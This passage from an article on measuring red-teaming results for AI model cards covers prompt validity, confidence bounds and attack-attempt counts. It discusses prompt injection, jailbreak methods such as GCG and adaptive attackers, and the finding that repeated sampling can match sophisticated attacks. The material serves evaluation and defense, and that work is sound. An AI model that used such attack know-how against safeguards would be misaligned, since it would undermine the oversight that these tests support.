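A filled cell is of little use if its prompts lack content validity, the extent to which the items in a test represent what the test is supposed to measure. A red-teaming prompt is valid in this sense if a model that complied with it would be doing something harmful.

Chouldechova and colleagues asked this question about a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts. Chu and colleagues had written the prompts, ten for each of 16 categories drawn from large AI providers' usage policies. Even with no attack applied, attack success rates ranged from 31% to 52% across the models, and were 80% or more in some categories, including adult content. Either the models were remarkably unsafe or many of the prompts weren't harmful. One adult content prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps and another asked how adult websites' paid subscriptions work, and the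 policies can't reasonably be read to forbid answering either.

Chouldechova and colleagues looked more closely at the ten prompts in the "political activities" category. OpenAI's policy at the time prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, would be borderline for seven, and would clearly not violate it for two.

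The prompt that was a clear violation asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Meta's Llama 3 refused it. Most of the others began with "Can you" or "Could you", so they could reasonably be read as questions about what the model was able to do. Several also left out necessary details, such as which candidate or which voters. Two didn't mention politics, so the "campaign" could have been for a product.

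Chu and colleagues reported attack success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models, and presented these rates as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. But if an attack succeeds on eight of these ten prompts, at least seven of the successes come from prompts that don't clearly violate the policy.

The re-reading is also a judgment, and parts of it are debatable. Chouldechova and colleagues rated a request for a large number of social media posts promoting a campaign as clearly not a violation, partly because Llama 3 replied by asking for more information. They concede that the exchange might have ended in a violation if it had continued, so the rating depends on the length of the conversation as well as the prompt. They also published a prompt-by-prompt account of only this category, so their account doesn't show that only one in ten of all 160 prompts was valid.

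A team can catch most bad prompts before it runs the test. One person writes the reply a model would give if it fully complied with the prompt, and a second person who knows the policy decides whether that reply breaks it. If they can't agree, they should rewrite or drop the prompt. The team still needs a separate rule for scoring real replies, but that rule can't fix a prompt whose answer would be harmless.

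Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether a reply would give the user more than a search engine could. A request for instructions that anyone can find in published papers would fail this check, but a request to compare several of those papers and pick the method that is easiest to carry out unnoticed would pass. They kept some prompts that failed, because developers may want models to refuse them anyway, but made sure that a significant share of the set passed.

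Valid prompts can still differ in difficulty across categories. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that testers have no principled way to match that difficulty, so a model may face an easy test on adult content and a very hard one on hate speech. If attacks succeed 10% of the time in one category and 2% in another, the difference may come entirely from the prompts. Testers can make the comparison more meaningful by drawing both sets of prompts from harmful requests that real users have sent.

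### Test prompts and real queries

Kaur measured how closely two public test sets resemble what people ordinarily ask chatbots, comparing AdvBench and 400 prompts from HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur scored similarity in two ways, one based on the words in each prompt and the other on a language model's representation of its meaning. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other (0.18 and 0.19 on the two methods) as to the real queries (about 0.06 on both).

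This result is unsurprising, since most people don't use chatbots to plan crimes, but it shows that a harm rate on AdvBench isn't an estimate of how often ordinary users will see harmful replies. Kaur says more generally that even a perfect score puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in real use unless some argument connects the test prompts to that use.

The comparison can't show whether the prompts resemble what real attackers send. Designers of adversarial tests aim for that resemblance, so a good test might look very different from everyday queries. To check how well the prompts match real attacks, researchers would need a large collection of genuine ones, and Kaur knows of none that is public. Developers that monitor their products for abuse are better placed to check, and a model card could report how closely its test prompts match the attempts they have seen.

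When a harm involves no attacker, test prompts should be based on how the people at risk write in ordinary conversations. For example, a person with an eating disorder who asks for a diet plan probably won't write anything like an AdvBench prompt.

### A minimum for coverage

No developer can test everything, and a card doesn't need to imply otherwise. A defensible minimum is for the card to list every category in the developer's usage policy and, for each one, either report a test or state that nobody tested it and why. For each test, the card should also name the languages, conversation lengths, types of input and tools covered. Yu and colleagues recommend much the same for benchmarks, arguing that a jailbreak test that openly excludes manipulation over several messages gives better guidance than one that leaves readers to guess its scope.

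A developer can have good reasons for leaving a category untested. The product may lack the feature that makes the harm possible, the law may restrict the testing, or the team may have judged the harm minor and spent its time elsewhere. Running out of time is an embarrassing reason, but disclosing it lets customers do the test themselves before relying on the product. "Not an intended use" is not an adequate reason, because the policy's purpose is to list unintended uses. For the assistant in the grid, an adequate entry might be: "Disordered eating: not tested in any language or format, because we had no clinician to review the replies before release."

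## How many prompts each harm category needs

A model card can list fraud as a tested category whether the team ran ten fraud prompts or ten thousand. The count matters most when every attack fails, because even a model with a serious weakness will often pass a test with few prompts.

### What a clean run rules out

Suppose attacks succeed on a model at some true rate *p*, and testers try *n* independent attack goals once each. Each attack fails with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

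(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were any higher, the testers would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one success. For small rates, the bound is about 3/n, because taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when no one in a drug trial has a particular side effect.

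| Upper bound to reach | Clean independent tests needed | Chance that a model at this rate passes 520 tests cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (1 in 20) | 59 | Almost none |
| 1% (1 in 100) | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 2,995 | 59% |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 29,956 | 95% |

Lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many tests. The last column uses the size of AdvBench, for which Kaur calculates a bound of 0.57% after a run with no failures. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would probably complete that test without failing.

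If a model passes every prompt, the three public schemes in the previous section give very different upper bounds on the attack success rate. AILuminate's 1,000 prompts per hazard give a bound of 0.3%, HarmBench's average of about 73 per category gives 4%, and AIR-Bench's 18 or so per risk give 15%.

Academic tests are often smaller still. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that commonly used sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers often test only part of a set, sometimes as few as 40 prompts. If no attack succeeds on 40 prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is still 7.2%. One reason for the small samples is the computation required. A widely used automated attack, at its default settings, runs the model 256,000 times for every prompt.

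The bound is an upper limit on the true rate, not an estimate of it. A model that passes 59 prompts has a bound of 5%, but it may never fail. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, warns that using the rule of three to assign a frequency to a side effect can make it look more common than it is.

The bound also depends on how thoroughly the testers looked for failures. When a study reports that a drug caused no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they checked for adverse events. A red-teaming bound likewise covers only the attack method the testers used and the successes their judge could recognize.

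### Ten categories at once

Suppose a developer runs 500 harmful prompts, 50 in each of ten categories, and every attack fails. The 95% upper confidence bound on the pooled attack success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/500), or about 0.6%. The bound for any one category is about 5.8%, because it is based on only 50 prompts.

Both figures are correct, but a customer who cares about fraud needs the fraud figure. Suppose attacks never succeed in nine of the categories and succeed 5% of the time in the tenth. The average rate across the 500 prompts is then 0.5%, which is within the pooled bound, and there is about an 8% chance that none of the 50 prompts in the weak category succeeds. Drug researchers face the same issue and apply the rule of three separately to subgroups of patients, such as age bands.

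A claim about all ten categories is harder to support. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of ten independent bounds is too low can reach 40%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error equally among the ten categories, leaving 0.5% for each. This raises each category's bound to 1 − 0.005^(1/50), or about 10%.

The right calculation depends on whether the developer is making a claim about one category or about all ten at once. If 50 fraud prompts produce no successful attacks, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the fraud success rate is below 5.8%. If all ten categories have the same result, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that every rate is below 10%. Claiming with that confidence that all ten rates are below 1% requires 528 prompts per category with no successful attacks, or 5,280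 in total. Bounding each rate separately at 1% requires 299 per category.

One test can count toward several categories. For its honesty tests of Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behavior, including lying and flattery. If one of those behaviors had never appeared, and the sessions were independent, the upper bound on its rate would have been about 0.07%. But a session should count toward a category only if it gives the model a real opportunity to misbehave in that way, and a session designed to invite flattery may do little to detect lies.

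### When some attacks succeed

The rule of three applies only when no attack succeeds. Otherwise, the standard tool is the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval, published in 1934.

Suppose 3 of 300 attacks succeed, an observed rate of 1%. The 95% interval for the true rate is 0.21% to 2.9%. The lower end is the rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would happen that rarely.

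A card should also state whether its bound is one-sided or two-sided. The rule of three puts the whole 5% error on one side, which suits readers who want to know how high the attack success rate could be. A two-sided interval splits the error between both ends, so its upper end is higher. With no successes in 300 tests, the one-sided upper bound is 1.0% and the two-sided upper bound is 1.2%. With 3 successes in 300, they are 2.6% and 2.9%. Either convention is acceptable if the developer chooses it before seeing the result.

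Rankings based on small counts of harmful replies can mean very little. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023) gave six models the same 939 prompts and had three people judge the replies. LLaMA-2 gave 3 harmful replies, ChatGPT 14, Claude 16 and GPT-4 23, so ChatGPT ranked second and Claude third. The exact confidence intervals for the harmful-reply rate are 0.8% to 2.5% for ChatGPT and 1.0% to 2.8% for Claude, which give no reason to think either was safer. LLaMA-2's lead over ChatGPT is more convincing, because a split as uneven as 3 to 14 would happen only about 1% of the time if the two were equally safe.

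The problem remains at higher failure rates. Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successes in 150 tests, where the interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. They add that the real uncertainty is probably much greater because the model's replies vary between runs and real users' prompts differ from the test prompts.

### Showing that a new model is safer

Bounding one model's failure rate takes far fewer prompts than showing that it fails less often than another model. In Kaur's example, an old model fails on 1% of prompts and a new one on 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, testers need about 3,679 prompts per model, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. Bounding the new model's failure rate at 1% takes 299 prompts.

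With 520 prompts, the old model should fail about five times and the new one two or three times, so chance could easily reverse their order. With 3,679 prompts, they should fail about 37 and 18 times, so a reversal is much less likely.

In Kaur's simulations, a test the size of AdvBench detects the improvement 22.6% of the time, and one with 400 prompts, the size of the HarmBench subset Kaur uses, detects it 18.7% of the time. Kaur takes only the number of prompts from each benchmark, so these percentages don't rate the benchmarks themselves. Kaur also assumes the failure rates and warns that published estimates for the leading models are sparse.

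Improvements are much easier to detect when failures are common. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 8% to 4% would take about 430 prompts per model. A developer whose old model was fairly unsafe can therefore show progress with a fairly small test, while one that has already reduced failures to 1% needs a much larger test to show further improvement.

Testers can also use fewer prompts by giving both models the same ones. Kaur's calculation treats the two runs as separate samples, but when the prompts match, testers can compare the models using only the prompts on which their results differ. In the best case, where the new model fails only on prompts that the old one also failed on, a simple version of this test needs about 1,350 prompts. Real models won't fit this pattern exactly, partly because their replies are random, so the number needed will usually be between 1,350 and 3,679.

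Drug studies also need more patients to compare two risks than to put an upper limit on one. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned for a group of 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the rate would be below 2.4 in 1,000. But some patients would have had liver problems without the drug, so the study also needed comparison groups, one of them with 10,000 patients.

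AI developers rarely plan this carefully before claiming an improvement. In its 2023 announcement *Claude 2*, Anthropic called the model "2x better at giving harmless responses" than Claude 1.3. Readers need the raw counts to judge such a claim. Beyer and colleagues count a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues among well-funded work by leading labs, but found that key results in it would have been inconclusive on public test sets alone.

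### Prompts that succeed or fail together

All these figures assume independent tests, which real test sets rarely contain. A team that needs 500 fraud prompts may write 20 and reword each 25 times. If the model refuses one request to impersonate a bank, it will probably refuse the same request with a different bank's name, so the rewording adds little information. Beyer and colleagues describe the prompts in AdvBench as highly repetitive in structure.

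Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of tests in each group of similar ones, and ρ (rho) measures how strongly results within a group agree. When ρ is 0, one result doesn't help predict the others in its group, and when ρ is 1, all tests in a group have the same result. The effective sample size is the total number of tests divided by the design effect.

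If ρ is only 0.1 for the 20 fraud prompts with 25 versions of each, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 500 prompts give about as much information as 147 independent ones. If no attack succeeds, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 2% instead of 0.6%.

Kaur calls this last step a rough shortcut. A better method, the beta-binomial model, lets each group have its own failure rate and calculates the probability of a run with no failures. In this example it gives a bound of about 1.2%, which shows that the shortcut's bound is too high but is still double the bound that ignores the grouping. Kaur recommends publishing both the exact interval for the raw count and one that accounts for similar prompts.

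If every attack fails, testers can't estimate ρ, because the results are all the same. They can use a value from an earlier model that failed on some of the prompts, or assume a cautious one. In the worst case, ρ is 1 and the 500 prompts count as only 20 independent ones, which gives an upper bound of 14% on the attack success rate. A developer should report both the total number of prompts and the number of distinct prompts it started from.

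Replies to the same prompt are also correlated. In the 2023 Claude 2 result discussed earlier, Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and flagged 4 of the prompts. If it flagged a prompt whenever at least one reply was harmful, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 replies were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

But the 1,640 replies gave less information than 1,640 independent tests would have. According to the card, the model went wrong in about half of the sampled replies to one flagged prompt, whereas it presumably answered most other prompts safely every time. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the replies would be equivalent to about 547 independent tests. Extra replies help measure how often a dangerous prompt works, but they can't replace prompts on other subjects.

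The same caution applies to human testers. If an expert sends a hundred probes and adjusts each one based on the last, Kaur counts them as one trial rather than a hundred.

### Harms too rare for a clean run to settle

For very rare harms, Kaur argues that no prompt set of feasible size can certify a model as safe. The argument compares two possibilities: either the model's harm rate is *p*, or it is half that, a reduction of the size that safety reports most often claim. A clean run is more likely at the lower rate, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much:

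Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

Multiplying the current odds that the model has the higher rate by Λ gives the updated odds. With 520 clean prompts and candidate rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ is about 0.07, which is the fourteenfold fall in the odds mentioned earlier. Solving the formula for the number of clean prompts shows how many are needed to reduce the odds by a chosen factor.

| Higher of the two rates | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
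|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column to use depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the model has the higher rate. It should then allow release only if testing lowers those odds to 1 to 100 or less, which means using the last column.

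Kaur sets the largest feasible test at 100,000 independent prompts. A clean run of that size won't halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1 in 72,000. It won't achieve the hundredfold reduction the regulator wants if the rate is below about 1 in 11,000. Rates this low can still matter, because a harm that occurs once in 100,000 requests would occur 100 times in 10 million.

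Kaur doesn't claim that biological weapons or any other category falls below these limits, since nobody has reliable figures for the true rates. The argument also depends on several assumptions, including a ceiling of 100,000 prompts, which is a judgment about budgets. With a million prompts, the limit would be ten times lower. But writing a million truly independent prompts is harder than sending them to a model, and a clean run is less informative when the prompts are similar.

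Comparing *p* with zero rather than with half of *p* would reduce the required numbers of prompts only by about half. The scoring rule can make a larger difference, because a judge that also counts borderline replies will record a higher rate, which may be high enough to test. The calculation covers prompts written in advance. A skilled attack that usually succeeds on unsafe models and rarely on acceptable ones could provide much more evidence per attempt, if the testers have checked it on a positive control.

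When a harm is fairly common, even a run with a successful attack can favor the lower of two possible rates. If the attack success rate is either 1% or 0.5%, one success in 520 tests reduces the odds of the higher rate about sevenfold, because a 1% rate should have produced about five successes. Kaur uses such results to argue against dismissing benchmarks altogether.

The paper is a July 2026 preprint from the research arm of the security company APIsec, and two versions in circulation differ by one prompt in several counts. Kaur claims no new mathematics and traces the central bound to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, so the main conclusion is easy to check without relying on the preprint. A model that fails on average once in 100,000 prompts would pass a test of 100,000 prompts 37% of the time, so passing can't be strong evidence that the model is any safer than that.

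*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ordinary sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero on the chance of a harmful output, because such outputs are so rare in models with safety training. It proposes raising this bound by steering the model toward harmful text as it writes, while keeping the calculation valid. A bound above zero can prove that a model is at least somewhat dangerous, but a developer claiming safety needs an upper bound.

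### Fixed minimums or target bounds

A customer can write a fixed minimum, such as 300 prompts in every category, into a contract and check it without knowing statistics. The minimum would stop a developer from claiming to have tested fraud after 20 prompts, and model cards would be easier to compare if every developer met it.

A required number of prompts gives developers a reason to add prompts even when they provide little new evidence. The easiest way to get from 30 fraud prompts to 300 is to reword each one ten times, and for a narrow harm there may not be 300 meaningfully different requests to write. Applying the same minimum to every harm might also require more testing of mild insults than anyone needs, while allowing a developer to stop at a 1% bound for biological weapons, where one success in 100 would be alarming.

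A better rule instead sets an upper bound on the attack success rate and makes it stricter for more severe harms. The number of tests can then be calculated from the bound, and developers can't easily comply by adding near-duplicate prompts, as long as the bound accounts for them. The targets below are illustrative, because no calculation can determine how much risk is acceptable.

| Severity | Target upper bound | Independent tests if none succeeds | Independent tests if one succeeds |
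|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 5% | 59 | 93 |
| High | 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Extreme | 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

The last column is included because a team that plans for zero successful attacks may see one. One success in 299 tests raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. The team might then add prompts until the bound looks acceptable, but a bound calculated that way no longer carries 95% confidence. Kaur recommends recording the categories, target rates, sampling method and decision rule before testing begins. The methoxyflurane researchers did part of this when they calculated in advance what zero events in 1,250 patients would establish.

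The targets also determine how many tests a coverage plan needs. The assistant in the previous section had nine filled cells in its grid, four for high-severity harms and five for extreme ones. Meeting the target in every cell would take 4 × 299 + 5 × 2,995 = 16,171 independent tests. The developer could reduce this to 6,588 by setting one target for each of the four subcategories it tested, but it could then make no separate claim about Hindi or long conversations. Either choice is defensible if the developer states it in the card.

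For some harms, the target will be too low for even a run with no successful attacks to demonstrate. Kaur recommends that developers then state this in the card and name the other evidence they are relying on, such as trials of whether access to the model makes people better at a dangerous task, or studies of the model's internal workings. Kaur acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how much either kind of result should change estimates of the risk.

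## How much attack effort to spend and how to count attempts

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that testers attempt each attack goal once. Real attackers can try again, so an attack success rate means little without the number of attempts per goal.

### What repetition does to a success rate

If each try at a goal succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* tries fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

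1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% within 10 attempts, 63% within 100 and 87% within 200. A developer could truthfully report any of these figures for the same model.

The formula describes a single goal, but a test set contains many goals, some much harder than others. Two models can therefore have the same one-shot ASR of 1% but very different ASRs after 100 tries at each goal. If one model fails on 1% of tries at every goal, attackers would achieve 63% of the goals. If the other fails on half the tries at 2% of the goals and never on the rest, they would achieve only 2%.

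When tries are independent repeats, putting the average success rate into the formula overestimates the result unless all the goals are equally hard, because extra tries add little on goals that were already easy and nothing on impossible ones. But an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts. Testers therefore have to measure how the success rate changes with the number of tries.

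Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives two measured points on the curve for prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Anthropic used Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan that adapts based on what works. The table compares the card's coding results with the formula's predictions. "Extended thinking" means the model reasons at length before it acts.

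| Model | One attempt | Predicted within 200 | Measured within 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 0.3% | 45% | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.5, standard | 0.7% | 75% | 17.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | 17.7% | Almost 100% | 70.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, standard | 29.9% | Almost 100% | 87.5% |

The measured rates are far below the predictions even though Shade could learn from its failures, so some of the goals must have been nearly impossible for it. A reader who knew only the 0.3% figure would have badly misjudged the model's resistance to a persistent attacker, whether or not they applied the formula.

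### The best of 392 responses against one

Chouldechova and colleagues found this error in a published comparison. Huang and colleagues compared their own attack, which varies the settings a model uses to generate text, with GCG, a computer-optimized attack, on Meta's Llama 2 13B. They reported attack success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

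One paper compared its own attack with another called GCG. For its own attack, it generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per prompt. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed only that one. For GCG, it generated one response per prompt. An attack that works on a prompt just 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so much of the gap between the two success rates could have come from the difference in the number of attempts.

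GCG used 500 rounds of optimization to produce its one response, so it wasn't a low-effort attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would use 392 of those rounds and count a success if any of them worked. A model card should likewise report the computation used to prepare an attack separately from the number of attempts against the model.

They also reran the experiment with 100 harmful prompts on two sizes of Llama 2, generating 49 responses to each prompt under every setting. The one-shot ASR stayed near 0.2 under all but the most random settings, while the ASR within 49 attempts rose as the settings made replies more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many prompts but gave a small chance to others that previously had almost none, and those small chances add up over 49 attempts.

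In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B the 160 prompts by Chu and colleagues discussed earlier, without using any attack. They sent each prompt 50 times with highly random sampling, and for 83% of the prompts, the judge counted at least one response as a success. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreak methods on this model, also with about 50 tries each. The best reached a success rate of 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so small differences between these figures are not meaningful, but plain repetition seems to have done about as well as sophisticated attacks.

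This result shows that a high ASR within 50 attempts doesn't prove that an attack is clever, so developers should also report the ASR that plain repetition achieves in the same number of attempts. It doesn't imply that a current model will comply if someone repeats a request 50 times, because Llama 2 came out in 2023 and many of the 160 prompts asked for nothing harmful.

### Fixed prompts, automated attackers and people

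Fixed prompt sets are the easiest tests to repeat, since a developer can run the same set on every version of a model and compare scores. But they only measure resistance to attacks that someone has already written. For example, Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark reuses attacks that expert red-teamers devised in its online arena and that worked against several models. Anthropic warns in the Opus 4.5 card that a model can resist such attacks and still fail against new ones, so a good score may give a false sense of security.

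An automated adaptive attacker changes its approach in response to what the model does. It is the most practical way to measure how attack success grows with effort, because testers can restart it on each goal with the same budget. The results apply only to that attacker, and a stronger one might succeed more often at every level of effort.

Attack success rates can depend heavily on the attacker. OpenAI tested GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models, on prompt injection scenarios that differed from those in its training. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. Testing with humans alone would have made GPT-5.1 look much more robust than it was.

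Skilled human red-teamers are slow and expensive, and each works differently. Their main advantage is that they can find failures nobody anticipated. Their success rates can be misleading, however. VentureBeat describes a challenge by Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute that involved 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. Every model failed, even though success rates ranged from only 1.47% to 6.49%.

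For a severe harm, a developer should use all three methods. If it can use only one, an adaptive attacker is usually the best choice for testing a claim about resistance, because it at least approximates someone trying to get past the safeguards.

### Why a campaign counts as one trial

The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent, and messages from a single attacker may not be. Suppose an expert spends a week attacking a model, sends 2,000 messages and never succeeds. Counting each message as an attempt would give an upper bound of 0.15% on the success rate, but all 2,000 could have failed for the same reason if the expert started with a mistaken idea of how the model's defenses work.

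This is why Kaur counts such a series of messages as one trial. A second trial requires a different person or a fresh run of an automated attacker, with nothing carried over from the first. After one failed campaign, the 95% upper bound on the campaign's success rate is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. Ten independent failures would reduce it to 26%. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these statistics in their own favor by counting messages as trials.

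The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's results within 200 attempts. Each series of attempts at one goal is a single trial, so the sample size is the number of goals. If the attacker carries lessons from one goal to the next, even these trials are not fully independent.

A single failed attack campaign can be strong evidence that a model is acceptable if testers know how often such campaigns succeed against both unsafe and acceptable models. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. Failure is then nine times as likely with the acceptable model (90% versus 10%), so one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to provide equally strong evidence if the unsafe model's harm rate were 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable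 model's were half that.

If the campaign would break both kinds of model 90% of the time, its failure is no evidence of which kind the testers faced. If the rates were 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns would be weaker evidence than the single failed campaign in the first example. An attack's success rate on unsafe models is therefore not enough to show how informative its failures are.

Testers need a positive control, a model already known to produce the harm, to learn how often their campaign breaks an unsafe model. They run the same campaign on the control several times and count the successes. If they can't break the control either, their failure to break the new model isn't evidence that the new model is safe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as controls but almost never report how often their testers break them.

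Estimating how often a campaign breaks an acceptable model is harder, because someone first has to establish that the model is acceptable, but a cautious upper estimate is enough to avoid overstating the evidence. Positive controls can also make a campaign look more informative than it is if the new model behaves better when it recognizes a test and the control doesn't.

A null result can look impressive without a control. Simon Willison, a software developer, describes a public challenge in which participants made 6,000 attempts to get an email agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to leak a secret, and none succeeded. That is encouraging, but the challenge used only one secret and one set of defensive instructions, and the result doesn't show whether the same people could have broken a weaker model. Willison still advises against using such agents where a successful attack could cause irreversible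 damage.

Anthropic's Opus 4.5 card has a better example of a positive control, although the company doesn't call it that. When the model operated a computer with extended thinking, Shade never succeeded within 200 attempts. Shade succeeded in 85.7% of scenarios against Sonnet 4.5 and in 28.6% against Opus 4.5 without extended thinking, so the zero can't simply be the result of an ineffective attacker.

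Opus 4.5's rate of zero probably comes from very few scenarios. The results section doesn't state the number, but every rate within 200 attempts in that table is a multiple of 1/14, which suggests 14 scenarios. If so, the upper bound on Opus 4.5's rate is 19%. The small sample would also explain why adding safeguards to Sonnet 4.5 seems to raise its rate from 85.7% to 92.9%, a difference of one scenario.

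### From the Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 cards to current practice

Readers can easily misunderstand figures from model cards, as a VentureBeat table comparing the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 shows. Its row for single-attempt coding attacks lists 4.7% for Opus 4.5 and 89% for GPT-5, but neither figure comes from a coding test.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and another passage in the VentureBeat article both attribute the 4.7% to Gray Swan's benchmark. On that benchmark, the rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within 100. The card's actual coding rates for one attempt are the 0.3% and 0.7% given above.

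The 89% comes from SPLX, a company that sells AI security tools. According to Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI's GPT-5* (2025), SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios on GPT-5 without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product normally gives its model). With a basic system prompt, the rate fell to 43%. SPLX tested for jailbreaks and harmful content, but also for whether the model refused tasks outside its assigned purpose, which is more a business requirement than a safety one.

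VentureBeat warns that the figures in its article differ in attempt counts, success criteria and the products under attack. The article also includes a much better comparison from Gray Swan's benchmark, where the attack success rate was 4.7% for Opus 4.5, 12.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.9% for GPT-5.1.

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from OpenAI's own jailbreak tests in four harm categories. For prompts about illicit activity and non-violent crime, 99.5% of the reasoning model's responses were not unsafe, compared with 93.4% for the faster model. The tests used known jailbreaks. The table doesn't give the number of prompts or the number of attempts at each, so readers can't tell how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

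Later cards give more detail. VentureBeat reports that the Opus 4.6 card separates results by product type, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, the attack success rate without safeguards was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

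Those computer-use figures may be higher than the 0% for Opus 4.5 because the attacker improved, the model became less resistant, or both. Anthropic said in the earlier card that it would develop stronger attacks for this test. A developer that changes its attacker should rerun the previous model against the new one, because otherwise nobody can tell which explanation is right.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, makes this kind of comparison. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes its results on a prompt injection benchmark:

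| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | – | 20.0% |

The right-hand column lets readers compare the models, which VentureBeat's coding row does not, because the models faced the same benchmark with the same number of attempts. Fifteen attempts is still a small number, and the 2.0% can't be compared with Opus 4.5's 10.0% within 200 attempts.

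The Opus 5 card also reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios are independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%, which is much firmer evidence than no successes in 14 scenarios. For the previous model, Opus 4.8, Anthropic had professional red-teamers attack 129 web environments that it had kept out of training, according to VentureBeat.

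OpenAI has also begun to report results separately by route of attack. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the GPT-5.6 card reports a low failure rate for prompt injections that arrive directly in the chat and a higher one for those that arrive through tools and outside content.

### Choosing the number of attempts

The number of attempts should match the attacker in the threat model. Testers should report the success rate after one attempt for someone who makes a single careless request, and within 100 or 200 attempts for someone who has time and a specific target.

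If a developer would suspend an account long before the 200th attempt, it could report the success rate within the number of attempts its monitoring usually allows. This is reasonable for users who ask for harmful material directly, but people who plant prompt injections don't need an account. Anthropic points out that a single malicious web page could affect every agent that reads it, so an injection on a popular page might get thousands of chances to succeed.

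With a fixed budget, making more attempts at each goal means testing fewer goals. A team with 3,000 tries could try 3,000 independent goals once each, or 30 goals 100 times each. If no attempt succeeds, the first design gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the one-shot ASR, and the second gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the ASR within 100 attempts. A reasonable compromise is to try every goal once and then attack a random sample of goals in each severe category many times.

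Testers who record the result of every attempt can publish the whole curve of success rate against number of attempts with almost no extra work. At a minimum, a card should give the success rate after one attempt and after two larger numbers of attempts, such as 10 and 100, along with the number of goals and the attacker's name and version. If the curve is still rising at the last attempt, the final figure understates the success rate an attacker could reach with more attempts. The developer should point this out and, for a severe harm, keep testing if it can.

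### What to disclose instead of a rate

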